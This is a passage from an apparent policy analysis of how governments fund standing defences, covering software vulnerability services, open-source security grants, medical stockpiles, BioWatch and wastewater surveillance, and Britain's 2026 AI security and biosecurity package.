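The auditors also found that money had been diverted from the £1.3 billion programme that helped pay for this work. In the programme's first two years, the government moved or lent £169 million, more than a third of the funding planned for those years, to other security priorities such as counter-terrorism. Of that, £69 million was not due to be returned. Those priorities may have been more urgent, but a service that succeeds by preventing incidents will usually lose when it competes with them for money. A protected budget is the obvious remedy.

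The NCSC has since tried to avoid running services for ever. In 2024 it said that it would build new ones only where the market could not, and would hand most successful ones to another public body or a company within three years. It later announced that it would retire Web Check and Mail Check in March 2026 because companies sell similar products. It is sensible to fund only what the market would not provide, and doing so frees staff for work that only the NCSC can do. However, small councils and charities that used the free versions may not buy replacements. Before closing a service, a funder could ask its smallest users what they plan to do and subsidise those who would otherwise go without.

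### Whether funding improves security

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of open-source funding is the Atlantic Council's *O$$ security* (April 2024). It compared the security practices of funded and unfunded projects among the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two large collections of reusable code, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. One tool searched for signs that each project had any of six kinds of funding. Another, the OpenSSF Scorecard, rated security practices from zero to ten, checking for example whether the project tested its code automatically and fixed known flaws.

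Researchers who asked whether more money brings better security answered "kind of". Python projects with support from an organisation through GitHub, from the donation platform Open Collective or from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, scored about a point higher on average. In npm, only organisational support through GitHub and support from Open Collective were associated with a better overall score. Sponsorship of individual developers seemed to make little difference. Projects with several funders did better than those with none or one.

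That caution is justified, because the study covered a single moment and well-run projects may find it easier to raise money. It recorded whether a project had a type of funding but not how much, so it does not show whether a second €100,000 would do as much as the first. Tidelift also required its projects to publish a security policy, which raises the score by itself. Finally, the Scorecard measures habits, so a project could spend a grant on an excellent audit and repair ten serious flaws without raising its score.

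Tidelift's own data provide limited evidence of cause and effect. Tidelift paid 26 projects to improve their scores and followed them for 20 months. Their scores rose, while those of a loosely defined comparison group stayed level or fell. This suggests that maintainers respond to payment, but more than half of them were either neutral about continuing the work without it or unlikely to do so. The second finding is more important for a service that needs to last, because some of the improvement could be lost when payment ends.

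GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* reports on a programme that trained and supported 125 maintainers of 71 projects. The maintainers fixed over 1,100 flaws, about 15 per project, and dealt with 176 leaked passwords and keys. Repaired flaws are a more direct measure of what a funder wants than a score for good habits, but GitHub was assessing its own programme, its own scanner had found the flaws, and there was no comparison group.

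Some projects may need more than extra staff. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) cites research suggesting that a program's growing size, complexity and accumulated shortcuts may affect its quality more than the number of people working on it. A project with that problem might do better to spend a grant deleting old features, which would leave less code to maintain when the grant runs out.

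### Backlogs, single contracts and missing patches

A growing backlog is usually the earliest sign that a service is failing, and there has already been a clear case at the ranking step. In February 2024 work slowed sharply at America's National Vulnerability Database, which the standards agency NIST runs and which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. VulnCheck calculated that NIST had not analysed 93% of the flaws that arrived over the next three months. NIST brought in a contractor and returned to its former pace, but by March 2025 it admitted that the backlog was still growing because new entries had risen by 32% in 2024.

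A funder should look at the age of waiting reports as well as their number, because a team can keep the number steady by clearing easy reports while dangerous ones go unaddressed. If the service publishes how long the slowest tenth of serious reports has waited, the funder and the public can notice problems before the next budget.

Dependence on one contract is easy to ignore, even when it is easy to spot, because nothing goes wrong until renewal. If a service has a 5% chance of losing its funding each year, the chance of at least one lapse in ten years is about 40%. A second funder helps only if it could keep the service going alone, at least for a while. A reserve may be simpler. For a service that costs $5 million a year, a reserve of $2.5 million would allow six months to arrange new funding in a crisis like CVE's. The contract should also require a year's notice of closure and let another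 operator take over the data, so that users do not depend on the departing contractor's goodwill.

The last sign is that few people install a patch. According to the Commission's plan, applying fixes is a greater challenge than disclosing flaws or releasing repairs. Deadlines seem to help. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already using, and federal agencies have deadlines for fixing them. The security-ratings firm Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on the list and 621 days to fix others. The list and its deadlines explain only part of this difference, because organisations already have good reason to hurry when criminals are using a flaw. Even 174 days is far too long, since attackers can start within hours.

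Emailing the operators of vulnerable servers is a cheaper measure, and the evidence for it is better because it comes from a controlled experiment. After the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL became public in 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, identified operators who still had not patched their servers and emailed a randomly chosen half of them. About a week later, 39.5% of those emailed had installed the patch, against 26.8% of the rest. If a government sent 50,000 such warnings and got the same effect, about 6,350 more operators would patch within the week, and the government would pay for little more than the scan and the emails. Roughly 30,000 operators would still be exposed. Some of them will not know how to install the patch or will be afraid of breaking something, and they need a person who can help.

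## Stockpiles and disease surveillance as standing defences

Software defenders get daily practice because reports of flaws keep arriving, but a respirator stockpile or a network of pathogen detectors may be in place for decades before the event it was built for. In that time the respirators expire, and most of the detectors' alarms are false because there are almost no real attacks to find. Good management can reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

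### A stockpile's running costs

A stockpile costs money every year even if it is never used. Replacing goods worth V that last L years costs V/L a year, plus storage. The US Strategic National Stockpile, which stores drugs, vaccines and equipment, held about $8 billion of goods before 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. If those goods lasted ten years on average, replacing them would cost $800 million a year, but the stockpile's annual budget was then only around $600 million. This is a rough estimate, because shelf lives vary and Project BioShield paid for some products separately, but it suggests that managers could not afford to replace everything.

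The stockpile provides supplies free of charge and can deliver the first of them within 12 hours of a request, which usually comes from a state governor. Fast, free supplies help in an emergency, but they also give states a reason to keep less of their own.

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the stockpile sent out 85.1 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that block most airborne particles, according to the National Academies' *The Nation's Medical Countermeasure Stockpile* (2016). Congress had paid for the protective equipment with emergency funding in 2007 and 2009. Manufacturers called for immediate restocking, but the government never substantially replaced the respirators, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*.

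Officials had designed the stockpile for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts told the Council on Foreign Relations that it never received enough money for pandemics. Robert Kadlec, who took charge of preparedness in 2017, acknowledged that he had concentrated on attacks with smallpox, anthrax and similar pathogens. This made some sense with a fixed budget, because almost nobody else buys smallpox vaccine, whereas mask factories have enough ordinary customers to stay open. But in a pandemic every country needs masks at once, and those factories can't make enough.

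By October 2020 the stockpile held eight times as many N95s as before COVID-19, according to *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile*, a page from the US health department (HHS). Wyoming Public Media (2020) put the number at 142 million in late November. These figures imply that the stockpile began the pandemic with no more than about 18 million, roughly a fifth of what it had handed out in 2009. Even 142 million would last only two weeks if ten million health workers used one a day.

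HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) made six recommendations, including one to reduce the risk of relying on foreign suppliers. All six were still open in April 2026. Buying more masks won't solve every problem. Government Executive's *Is the strategic national stockpile ready for the next emergency?* (2024) reports that Congress's auditors found HHS had still not resolved the difficulties states had in requesting and receiving supplies.

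### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a government tests the air at 1,000 sites every day, and each test has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. It will get about one false alarm a day, or 3,650 in ten years. If there is one real release in that time and the detectors have a 90% chance of catching it, the chance that any given alarm is real is about one in 4,000. In general,

P(real, given an alarm) = d × r / (d × r + f × n)

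Here r is the number of real releases, d the chance of detecting each, n the number of tests when there is no release, and f the false-alarm rate. Making the detectors more sensitive hardly changes the result, because even if they never missed a release, only about one alarm in 3,650 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the government would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in four million.

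Even if AI made releases ten times as common, only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

A second test on each positive sample is more useful. If it confirms 90% of real detections and 1% of false ones, about 36 false alarms remain over the ten years, and roughly one alarm in 46 is real. With a third test of the same quality, about two in three alarms would be real. These figures assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless bacterium that shares genes with a dangerous one could cause a false positive on all three.

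False alarms also weaken the response to a real attack. An official who has investigated hundreds of them has good reason to doubt the next one and will probably wait for more evidence before closing an airport or handing out antibiotics.

### BioWatch

President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the first detectors were in place within 80 days. Collectors in more than 30 American cities draw air through filters, which staff take to a laboratory once a day. The laboratory tests them for a few dangerous agents using polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. A result can take 36 hours: 24 to collect the air, up to four to retrieve and transport the filter, and up to eight to test it. The system cost nearly $87 million in 2015, according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015).

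From 2003 to 2014 BioWatch declared 149 positive results, and none came from an attack. If about 600 collectors had run throughout, they would have produced some 2.6 million daily samples, or about 17,600 for each false alarm. That false-alarm rate is about 18 times lower than that of the detectors in the example.

Most of the BioWatch alarms came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a serious infection. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to measure how common the relative was in city air. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that the repeated alarms had led to tense deliberations among officials over whether to order mass emergency measures.

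By the end of 2012 BioWatch had adopted a stricter threshold and new tests that could tell the two bacteria apart, and it declared no further positives through 2014. However, a stricter threshold can make a test miss real attacks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted BioWatch to detect attacks that would cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that the department had never worked out how sensitive the system had to be. Nobody can test BioWatch by releasing live anthrax in a city, so two years without an alarm are weak evidence that it works.

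DHS spent years on a faster replacement, a "laboratory in a box" that would test the air automatically and give results within six hours. It cancelled the purchase in 2014. The department's cost comparison had made the new system look like a bargain:

| System | Tests per day | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing BioWatch | 1 | $85 million |
| Existing BioWatch, if run more often | 3 | $205 million |
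| Automated system, excluding its purchase | 6–8 | $96 million |

The automated system saved money only compared with a version of BioWatch that DHS was not running. Testing more often could also have produced more false alarms.

DHS abandoned a second upgrade in 2018. A third, called BD21, would have combined continuous sensors with software that looks for anomalies. GAO's *Biodefense* warned, however, that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals similar to those of a biological agent. DHS later paused BD21, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

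Faster detection may not have been the best use of the money. GAO cites a model of an anthrax attack in which more people die when detection takes two days and distributing medicine takes ten than when detection takes five days and distribution takes two. A city that moved staff from distributing antibiotics to running detectors could therefore have more deaths.

The DHS Office of Inspector General found in *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021) that BioWatch had detectors in only 22 states and tested for only six of 14 known threats. The programme had also stopped running regular full-scale exercises, which had previously revealed problems such as laboratories without backup staff. Its collectors missed 906 samples over about 21 months because they lost power, sometimes after somebody had unplugged them.

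The short list of agents matters more than the missed samples or the state count. An attacker who can choose or modify a pathogen can avoid the agents on the list, and AI may make that easier. With about 600 collectors, 906 missed samples would be only about 0.2% of the total. The state count exaggerates the gap in coverage, because BioWatch covers many of the largest cities.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior officials, first recommended in 2015 that DHS shut down BioWatch unless it could find better technology. Its 2021 report, *Saving Sisyphus*, argued that hospitals would probably notice sick patients before BioWatch results arrived, and explained that Congress did not want to close the system until a replacement was ready. Keeping BioWatch running costs about $80 million a year and has cost more than $800 million since 2015.

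There is still a case for BioWatch. DHS maintains that early warning with a rapid response would save lives. The programme might also deter attackers, an effect GAO did not try to assess. It also gives city officials and laboratories a reason to plan together, though a funder could pay for the planning and exercises without the daily filters.

BioWatch ran in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025 (DHS, *CWMD 2025 Statistics*). In April 2026 Congress broke up the office that managed it and moved an $84 million "Biological Support Program" to the federal disaster agency (Congressional Research Service, *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, 2026). That program probably includes BioWatch. The president's 2027 budget would instead fund BioWatch within CISA, the cyber agency, according to AFCEA, a defence-industry association.

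### Wastewater surveillance

Many viruses pass into the faeces of infected people, often before those people see a doctor. A sample from one sewage works can therefore give information about everyone connected to it, including people who never get tested. Laboratories usually run PCR tests on these samples for viruses they have chosen in advance, such as influenza, polio or the virus that causes COVID-19.

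Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured how much warning sewage testing gave in New Haven, Connecticut, in the spring of 2020. The amount of virus in sewage sludge rose one to four days before hospital admissions and six to eight days before officials reported positive tests. Most of that six-to-eight-day lead came from slow reporting, because the virus rose in sludge at most two days before patients gave their samples. Sewage testing is more useful where few people get tested or most infections are mild, and adds little warning where patient testing is quick and widespread.

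Sewage testing can detect polio outbreaks that doctors miss, because most infected people have no symptoms. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London sewage, and the government offered young children an extra vaccine dose before anyone in the city was known to have been paralysed. In New York State that year, doctors diagnosed polio in a paralysed man before scientists found the virus in stored sewage from earlier months, which nobody had previously tested for polio.

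Wastewater surveillance can't cover every attack. It misses homes with septic tanks, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so its victims would probably reach hospital before sewage samples showed much. A positive sample also doesn't identify who is infected.

It does have a great advantage over BioWatch because it detects real disease every winter. Health departments can use the results to prepare for influenza and COVID-19, which keeps staff in practice and lets them check the results against hospital records. A network that is useful in ordinary years is also more likely to keep its budget.

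Even so, its funding is uncertain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started a national wastewater monitoring system in September 2020 and expanded it with pandemic relief money. The administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting the system's funding from about $125 million a year to about $25 million, less than a third of what BioWatch costs. Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* reports that Congress generally provided no emergency money for health programmes that year, so the system has to compete with other programmes for regular funding. The data is still in demand, and FedScoop's *DHS seeks information on AI-powered biosurveillance* reports that Georgetown University and MedStar Health planned to use wastewater results, among other data, to watch for outbreaks during the 2026 World Cup.

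### Metagenomic sequencing

A PCR test detects only the genetic sequences it was designed to find. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software then compares them with known genomes or assembles them into new ones. Chinese scientists used it to identify the COVID-19 virus in lung fluid from a patient admitted to a Wuhan hospital in December 2019, when no test for the virus existed.

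A new virus would be much harder to detect in sewage, because it would make up a tiny part of the sample. If one genetic fragment in ten million came from the virus, a laboratory that read ten million fragments would have a 37% chance of missing it entirely. It would need to read a billion to expect a hundred viral fragments. If reading a billion fragments cost $1,000, daily tests at 100 sites would cost $36.5 million a year, less than half of BioWatch's budget.

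False alarms are a problem here too, because sewage is full of harmless viruses that nobody has catalogued. A system that flagged every unfamiliar sequence would raise alarms constantly. It could instead flag only sequences that are becoming steadily more common, as those from a spreading infection would. But if it tracked a million unknown harmless sequences, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of appearing to spread in a given week, it would still raise ten false alarms a week on average.

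Requiring the same pattern in a second city would remove almost all false alarms if the two cities' results were independent. They often aren't, because a change in what people eat can alter the plant viruses in both cities' sewage at once. Waiting for a second city also gives a real infection time to spread. A funder would do better to respond to the first signal with cheap further tests, such as a PCR test designed for the suspicious sequence, and save emergency measures for when those tests are positive.

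### Spending after a crisis

American spending on preparedness tends to rise sharply after an emergency and then fall:

| Period | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | Multibillion-dollar emergency funding | 85 million respirators ready for the influenza pandemic |
| 2010s | About $600 million a year for the stockpile | Most of the respirators not replaced |
| 2020–2021 | $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief for stockpile supplies | Many more respirators and ventilators |
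| 2026 | Generally no emergency money for health programmes | Upkeep depends on ordinary budgets |
| 2027 (proposed) | $3.3 billion for ASPR, which runs the stockpile | $355 million less than in 2026 |

The relief figure comes from GAO, and the 2027 proposal comes from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The relief money alone equalled about ten years of the stockpile's earlier budget.

Some decline in spending is reasonable, because a full warehouse needs fewer purchases, and the proposed cut of about 10% to ASPR is modest. But supplies bought all at once also expire at about the same time. If respirators last five years, a stock bought in 2020 needs replacing in 2025, when voters and politicians are thinking about other things. A funder can avoid this by buying a fifth of the stock each year.

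Steady buying is also cheaper than buying in a crisis. If a respirator costs 80 cents and lasts five years, keeping 100 million of them costs $16 million a year, plus storage. In a crisis the price might rise to $5, and the same number would cost $500 million, which would otherwise pay for more than 30 years of replacements. The steady buyer would also have the respirators on the first day of the crisis.

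### Keeping supplies and factories ready

Congress can approve money for several years at once, but a later Congress can take it back, as it did with much of Project BioShield's ten-year fund. The other remedies are meant to make preparedness cheaper.

One way to cut the cost of a stockpile is to check whether old stock still works. The American government tests drugs in its stockpiles and extends their expiry dates if they pass. Robbe Lyon and colleagues (2006) found that 88% of the batches tested could be kept for at least another year, and the average extension was more than five years. By the V/L formula, doubling a product's life halves the annual cost of replacing it. Extending expiry dates works better for tablets kept in good conditions than for masks, whose straps can deteriorate.

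Another is to keep the reserve in hospitals or with their suppliers, who use the oldest items first and replace them with new ones. The largest stock that can rotate without waste is

S = u × L

where u is normal annual use and L the shelf life. A hospital group that uses a million respirators a year, each good for five years, can hold five million and throw none away. If a pandemic raised its use twentyfold, those would last three months. Taiwan has contracted companies to renew its reserves of protective equipment in a similar way. Rotation can't help with a smallpox treatment because hospitals normally use none, so a government has to accept that most of what it buys will expire.

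Governments can also pay factories to stay ready. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, expanded during the 2009 pandemic and nearly went bankrupt when orders dried up. In January 2020 its co-owner Mike Bowen told the health department that he had four idle respirator lines that would be difficult and expensive to restart. The department did not accept the offer at the time. A modest annual payment might have kept those lines in working order.

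Keeping factories ready to produce reduces the stock a country needs, because the stock only has to last until production meets demand. If hospitals use five million respirators a day and factories need 60 days to meet that demand, the country needs a stock of 300 million. Cutting the delay to 30 days would halve that to 150 million. Swett and Patel therefore want the health department to look for technologies where payments of this kind would speed up supply.

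Paying for readiness doesn't guarantee it. From 2012 the American government paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a Baltimore factory available for emergencies. In 2021 workers there contaminated Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine with ingredients from another vaccine, and millions of doses had to be thrown away. A contract should require the factory to make products regularly and pass inspections, so that its staff already know the job when a pandemic starts.

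Vaccines that can be quickly adapted to a new pathogen might eventually replace part of the stock. Kuiken and Gottron (2023), in *The Strategic National Stockpile*, point out that the government still has to store finished products until such technologies are proven.

### The Biodefense Commission's 2026 update

In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI to the 15 technology priorities it had set in 2021, the first addition since then. It had held a public meeting in June with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks for investment in:

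- surveillance and forecasting that combine human, animal, plant and environmental data
- diagnosis, the discovery of treatments and vaccines, and response planning
- forensic tools that help trace where a pathogen came from and whether somebody designed it with AI
- watermarks and other ways of tracing sequences generated by AI
- secure facilities for testing AI models before release
- screening of DNA makers, automated laboratories and other places where a digital design can become a real organism

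It also wants the government to share information about biological threats with AI companies, and the companies to give agencies access to advanced models.

The commission cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use a leading AI model. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices using models from 2025. The evidence is a good reason to prepare, but funders can't use it to estimate how many attacks to expect.

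The update doesn't rank or price its requests, which makes it hard to use as a budget. Several requests are for permanent services, such as surveillance and DNA screening, that need staff every year. The commission does recognise that datasets, test facilities and experts have to be in place before a crisis.

The clearest new commitment since July is a DHS prize for algorithms that find biological threats in metagenomic data from the environment. DHS invited teams to compete in September, offering up to $999,990 in total (Camden 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). On 17 November it named eight finalists, who won up to $10,000 each (Newsroom America 2026). The prize doesn't fund sample collection, and its total value is about 1% of a year's spending on BioWatch.

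Julie Brewer, a senior official in the DHS research directorate, said in September that it would make "large investments" in biosurveillance, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). She gave no figure. The directorate already tests detectors in New York's subway and is considering new sites in cities such as Austin, Miami and Seattle. Given BioWatch's history, it should decide what size of attack the detectors must be able to detect before it buys many of them.

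### Lessons for software defence

The false-alarm calculation applies directly to software. A scanner that examines millions of lines of code will produce mostly false reports unless its error rate is very low, and a second AI model may repeat the first one's mistakes. But a funder can reasonably ask for a working demonstration with every serious report, while no pathogen detector could provide one.

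Slow installation of patches is like slow distribution of medicine in the anthrax model. Funding also follows a similar pattern, since CVE nearly closed in 2025 while its work was growing.

Every extra nurse needs another mask, but anyone can copy a software repair at almost no cost. A funder of software repairs therefore doesn't need to ration copies or keep a factory ready to make them.

No one can stockpile repairs for flaws that nobody has found. Hospitals can keep backups, spare equipment and experts on call, but these also deteriorate. A backup may not work with a newer system, and an emergency team forgets procedures that it never uses. Hospitals can address this by using the reserve regularly, as they would when rotating a stock of masks. A hospital that restores a different system from its backups each month can find a faulty copy before an attack leaves it with no other.

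## Deciding who pays and who gets access

Who pays for a defence can affect who gets to use it and on what terms. A company that helps pay may expect the defence to run on its own products, and a country that pays nothing may have to wait for a model that its neighbours already use. Britain drew on both public money and gifts from AI companies for a package of defences in October 2026, so it is a useful case for comparing the two.

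### Britain's package of October 2026

On 24 October, days after the PHP flaws had forced British government services offline, the government announced a set of AI measures for its coming Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives these sums for security:

| Item | Public money |
|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million |
| Monitoring of biological threats, and medical countermeasures | £65 million |
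| AI Security Institute (addition to its existing budget) | £120 million |
| National Cyber Shield, including a £25 million fund for British companies | £60 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70 million |

These sums add up to £415 million, or about £6 for each person in Britain. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts the package at around £600 million, but that total includes money for chip design, local projects and investment in British AI companies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also provided £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, and £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. It is unclear how far the £154 million overlaps with the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and NERV.

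The AI Security Institute tests powerful models, often before their release. Its £120 million adds to the £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and that of its American equivalent at $10 million. The extra £120 million would therefore cover almost two years of the institute's spending. This looks like a good use of public money because independent tests are hard to fund privately.

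The case for NERV is more mixed. It will use AI to look for weaknesses in British infrastructure, and companies already do plenty of this. But they mostly search shared code, while NERV could find the particular hospitals and water companies that have not installed a fix. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two earlier government pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. NERV could relieve a real shortage if it also helps fix the weaknesses it finds.

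The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government will pay £100 million. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The £200 million that news reports described as model credits is therefore a maximum, and part of it will come in other forms. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will contribute expertise and tools. The government did not state the value of these contributions or say how many years any of the money has to last.

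### What a model credit is worth

Model credits usually cost the giver less than their face value, and they are often worth less than that to the receiver too.

Suppose a company gives a laboratory £100 million of credits, and the laboratory uses £60 million of them before they expire. The laboratory would have bought £6 million of that use anyway, so the company loses £6 million in sales. The other £54 million is extra use, which costs the company £21.6 million to provide if computing costs it 40p for each £1 at list price. The gift therefore costs the company £27.6 million. The laboratory saves £6 million in cash. If the most it would have paid for the extra use is half the list price, that use is worth £27 million to it, and the whole gift is worth £33 million.

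These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be very different. If the company doesn't have enough computers to serve all its paying customers, each £1 of credits may cost it close to £1. The recipient may also gain something it could not buy, such as a model the company does not sell to the public. But then most of the value comes from the access, which the company could provide without credits.

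A government should not add credits and cash into a single total, as the Cabinet Office did when it described the lab as having up to £300 million of backing. Suppose the lab's £100 million of cash has to last five years, and each scientist costs £200,000 a year including equipment. The lab could employ 100 people, each with £400,000 of credits to use every year. They might use that much by running many AI agents or training their own models. More likely, the lab will run short of cash for scientists, samples and experiments long before it runs out of credits.

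Credits also give a company influence that individual taxpayers don't have. Scientists learn to use its models, build their software around them and may need to buy more credits when the free ones run out. They may also choose problems that suit a language model over equally important ones that need laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab while the AI Security Institute, another publicly funded body, tests their models. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who used to advise the Prime Minister on AI and now leads Anthropic's international work. Such career moves are common and do not prove improper influence, but they are a good reason to publish the agreements with the companies. The agreements should let the lab switch suppliers and publish results that its donors dislike.

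### Taxes, levies and matched funding

Most of the alternatives put the cost on somebody else, but each has its own weakness:

| Source | Who bears the cost | How stable it is | What the payer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | All taxpayers | Depends on each government's priorities | Ministers choose the defences |
| Levy on AI developers | Developers and their customers | Steady while the law lasts, but varies with sales | A claim to be consulted |
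| Matched funding | Taxpayers and donors | If donors leave, public money may stop too | Donors steer public money as well as their own |
| Model credits | The AI company | Ends when the credits run out or expire | Users who depend on its products |
| Pooled international fund | Taxpayers in several countries, and sometimes donors | Can survive the loss of one member | A share in decisions |

General taxation suits defences that protect nearly everyone, and it does not tie the defence to a supplier. But a later government can take the money back, as happened to much of Project BioShield's ten-year fund.

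A levy would charge part of the cost of defence to the companies whose models create some of the risk. New York has already enacted a small levy. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets up an office to oversee developers of the most powerful models and requires large developers to share the cost of running it. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

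Other proposals are more ambitious and much further from becoming law. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the shares of certain AI companies for a public fund that would make yearly payments to Americans (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Senator Mark Kelly has suggested that AI companies contribute money to help workers, without naming an amount. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed a tax on large-scale corporate use of AI. OpenAI has floated taxes related to automated labour to fund social programmes (Bloomberg Tax, *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*). The head of the French AI company Mistral wants a levy on AI providers' revenue to fund culture (ITPro, *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*).

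*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for research on "token taxes", surcharges on model use that the seller collects at the point of sale. The taxes are meant to offset the economic harm from automation, such as a shrinking tax base. They could help countries that have no AI companies, since these countries could tax what their own residents buy.

None of these proposals would spend the money on shared defences against attacks. The nearest precedent is in influenza, where vaccine makers and other companies that use the World Health Organization's network of flu laboratories together pay it about $28 million a year, which is meant to equal half the network's running costs. The companies rely on the network to learn which strains are circulating, so charging them is easy to justify.

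An AI levy would be harder to design. If developers sold £10 billion of services in Britain, a 1% levy would raise £100 million a year, as much as the government has promised the lab in total. But developers would pass some of it on to customers, including hospitals. Attackers who use a free downloadable model would pay nothing, and neither would the model's developer if it had no sales. A flat levy would also charge a careful developer as much as a careless one with the same sales. A government could lower the rate for companies whose safeguards do well in independent tests, though it would then need tests that companies can't easily game.

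A finance ministry might also treat the levy as a reason to cut its own contribution. American law addresses this risk in drug regulation. Companies pay fees towards the review of new medicines, but the regulator may collect them only if Congress keeps its own funding for the regulator above a set level. A levy for shared defences could use the same condition.

Matched funding is politically easier because companies don't have to contribute. In 2024 Britain started a Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.22 million and invited companies to add more, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead*. Under a true match, the government would instead add a fixed amount for each pound that donors give. Suppose a one-for-one match raises company gifts from £30 million to £50 million. The government spends £50 million to bring in £20 million of new private money,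 and the companies choose where all £100 million goes. That may be a fair price if the companies know which repairs matter most, but matching is a poor way to fund defences they would not choose, such as wastewater testing in poor towns.

### Whether public money replaces private money

Some economists would object that public money may crowd out what companies already spend. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian set out the conditions in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). In their model, company i has wealth wᵢ, gives gᵢ to a public good and keeps xᵢ for itself:

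xᵢ + gᵢ = wᵢ and G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

Suppose three companies have $280 million each, and each cares about how much it keeps and the total spent on a shared defence, but not about who pays for it. Each wants the total to equal one ninth of what it keeps, so each gives $10 million and keeps $270 million, and the defence gets $30 million. Now the government taxes each company $4 million and spends the $12 million on the same defence. Each company cuts its gift to $6 million, so it still keeps $270 million and the defence still gets $30 million. Economists call this the neutrality result. It holds as long as the government taxes only the companies that give, and takes no more from any company than that company was already giving.

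If the $12 million comes from taxpayers who were giving nothing, the defence's total funding rises only slightly, from $30 million to $30.4 million. The public money would take the defence past the level the three companies want to pay for, so they cut their combined gifts from $30 million to $18.4 million. The companies stop giving altogether only when public spending passes about $31 million, and from then on each public dollar adds a full dollar. With $50 million of public money, the defence has $20 million more than it had at the start. According to the model, a government that pays a little towards a defence that companies already support mostly saves the companies money. The government does better to pay for almost all of a defence, or to choose one that companies ignore.

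Unlike the companies in the model, real companies care who pays. James Andreoni pointed out that people also get satisfaction from giving itself, which he called "warm glow". Companies also get publicity, and one that wants its name on a repair fund has less reason to withdraw when the government gives too. Public money may also pay for something that private money does not. For example, a grant for maintainers' salaries can make a company's free scanning more useful, which may lead the company to do more of it.

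The evidence on whether government funding displaces private gifts is mixed. In 2017, René Bekkers and Arjen de Wit combined the results of earlier studies. In laboratory experiments, which resemble the model, an extra dollar from the government reduced private gifts by 64 cents on average. Outside the laboratory, it was associated with a rise of about six cents. The second figure could be misleading, since governments and donors may both respond to the same need. Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011), who used statistical methods to deal with this problem, found that a government grant reduced private gifts to American charities by about 75%, mostly because the charities did less fundraising. A funder can guard against that by requesting that an open-source foundation keep asking companies for donations, and perhaps by paying for the person who does it.

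Research by companies seems to work differently. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied changes in defence spending and found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by 5% to 6%. Public projects may have paid for laboratories and knowledge that made private research more productive. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for defences against AI-enabled threats.

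The companies announced their gifts to the British lab together with the public money, so the government may have attracted them. But some of that help might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, already runs a programme against biological threats, with more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. The lab's managers should find out what those partners are doing before spending public money on the same work.

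### Making careless vendors pay

Subsidies can also reward companies for selling unsafe products. Suppose a software vendor could prevent flaws in its product for $2 million. The flaws would cost its customers $10 million, but the vendor would lose only $1 million in sales, so it leaves them in. A public funder then repairs the flaws for $3 million. The vendor keeps its customers, taxpayers have paid more than prevention would have cost, and the vendor has even less reason to be careful next time.

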